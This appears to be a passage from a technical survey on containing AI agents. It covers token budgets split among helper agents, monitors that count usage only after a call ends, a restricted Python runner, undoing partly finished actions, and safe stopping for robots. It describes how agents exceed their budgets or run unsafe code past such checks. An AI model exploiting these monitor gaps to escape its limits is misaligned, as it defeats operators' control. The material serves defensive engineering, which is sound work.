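Many existing tools limit the number of steps or check spending only after each call. Khan tested five such mechanisms on a task with repeated retries, and all five let it exceed the budget in every one of 30 runs.

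### Dividing a budget between helpers

Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent gives its helpers to total no more than its own. They suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning whatever a helper doesn't use to a shared pool.

Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens and three helpers. It keeps 10,000 and gives each helper 30,000. A helper may start a call only if its remaining budget covers the most tokens the call could use.

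1. The research helper uses 18,000 tokens and returns 12,000.
2. The analysis helper uses 25,000 and returns 5,000, so the parent now has 27,000 available.
3. The writing helper fails twice, using 14,000 tokens each time. It has 2,000 left and can't start a third attempt.
4. The parent gives it another 12,000, and the third attempt succeeds.

The helpers have used 18,000 + 25,000 + 42,000 = 85,000 tokens, and the parent has 15,000 left. If each attempt had received a new budget of 30,000 tokens, the helpers could have used 150,000.

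The delegation rule in *AgentCap* (2026) requires a helper's call budget to be no larger than its parent's. By itself, this rule doesn't limit the combined budget of the helpers, because a parent with 100 calls could create three helpers with 100 calls each.

Ye and Tan tested their system in four experiments, all with small Gemini 2.5 models.

| Task | Size | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, compared with 6 rounds and no token limit | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
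| Research by three agents | 50 topics | Separate budgets within a total of 100,000 tokens | Budgets never added up to more than the total |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning at the longer limits | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Writing crisis messages | 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

The limits clearly reduced spending on the coding problems, but the agents with limits solved five fewer. That difference isn't statistically significant, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. These agents also received prompts about their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much the limits and the prompts each saved. In the puzzle experiment, 26% of the attempts with a 30-second limit ran out of time.

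Ye and Tan's monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call ends, so an agent can exceed its budget before the monitor stops it. In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. If each of the three helpers in the example exceeded its 30,000-token budget by the same 16,000, they would use 138,000 tokens together, even though their budgets added up correctly.

A system can prevent this by reserving the maximum usage before each call, if the provider enforces that maximum. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) does this and charges the reservation to the agent and every agent above it. If a call may have run but its usage is unknown, the system charges the full reservation.

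### Running generated Python under limits

Agents also write programs and run them immediately, and a token budget doesn't limit these programs. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) runs generated Python through a restricted translator, which rejects constructs outside a permitted part of the language and executes the rest statement by statement, with checks on loops and function calls. Its safety test limited each program to 100,000 loop passes, 20 levels of nested function calls and 200 milliseconds of running time.

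STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. But Shinde and colleagues chose the permitted functions and libraries to suit those safe programs, so STELP would probably reject more safe programs in other settings. STELP blocked 311 of the unsafe programs for calling an unpermitted function and 70 for containing `while True`. The timeout caught another 19, including some that deadlocked, meaning that parts of the program waited for each other forever.

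STELP makes some of its checks only when execution reaches the relevant line. In one of Shinde and colleagues' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds an entry to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops it at the last step, after the database has changed. Checking the whole program before running it could have prevented the change.

### Stopping halfway through a task

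Ethereum can undo an unfinished transaction because every change is in its own ledger, but an agent's actions are spread across other people's systems. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the agent stops partway through, it can get a refund for the flight, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the email.

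A timeout can leave it unclear whether a payment went through, because the bank may have paid before the connection failed. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. Some payment services prevent this by accepting a unique key for each payment, which the agent reuses when it retries, and carrying out only one request per key.

Atomix treats actions differently depending on whether it can undo them. It makes refundable bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails, but it holds back emails and money transfers until the task is ready to complete. In a test where 30% of tool calls had an artificial fault, an agent using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted effects behind. Six other recovery methods did so in 0–7% of tasks, and a seventh, which replayed the task from saved checkpoints, did so in 16 of 30 (53%). In a separate test, Atomix blocked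 all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and sent all 500 valid ones.

These results depend on someone correctly marking which actions are reversible. Holding back an action also doesn't work if the agent needs the real response to continue, such as a reply to its email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents included a way to undo actions.

Stopping a robot can be dangerous too. A humanoid robot may fall if someone cuts its power, so an emergency stop has to hand over to a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable position. The robot also has to stay in states from which that controller can do this. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes training a neural network to estimate which states those are, but such an estimate doesn't prove that the controller will work from a given state.

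*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that, for a fixed stopping controller, whether a stop will succeed depends on the robot's state when the stop begins, not on which policy was in control before. A proof can therefore leave out the larger network, as with the braking guard in the previous section.

### Proving the stopping routine

A practical approach is to prove bounds for the ordinary code, cap the calls to models and tools, and prove that the stopping routine is short and safe. The cap has to leave enough time for that routine. Suppose a booking agent must finish or cancel everything within 60 seconds. Its stopping routine makes up to three cancellation requests, with at most two attempts each and a 2-second timeout per attempt. The requests take at most 12 seconds, and the routine's own code is proved to take at most 1 second. If the agent may also be in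 the middle of a booking that can't be interrupted and could take another 5 seconds, the operator has to tell the main task to stop no later than 60 − 12 − 1 − 5 = 42 seconds after it starts.

Rex has to make a similar allowance, since it can't stop a program inside a kernel function until that function returns. Budgets need one too. If the parent agent in the earlier example needs 3,000 tokens to report what its helpers finished, it has to reserve those tokens so the helpers can't use them.

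The 60-second bound doesn't guarantee that the cancellations succeed. If the hotel's booking service is down, both attempts fail, and the routine should record the open booking and alert a person. It shouldn't call a language model to decide what to cancel, because that call would need its own cap and fallback.
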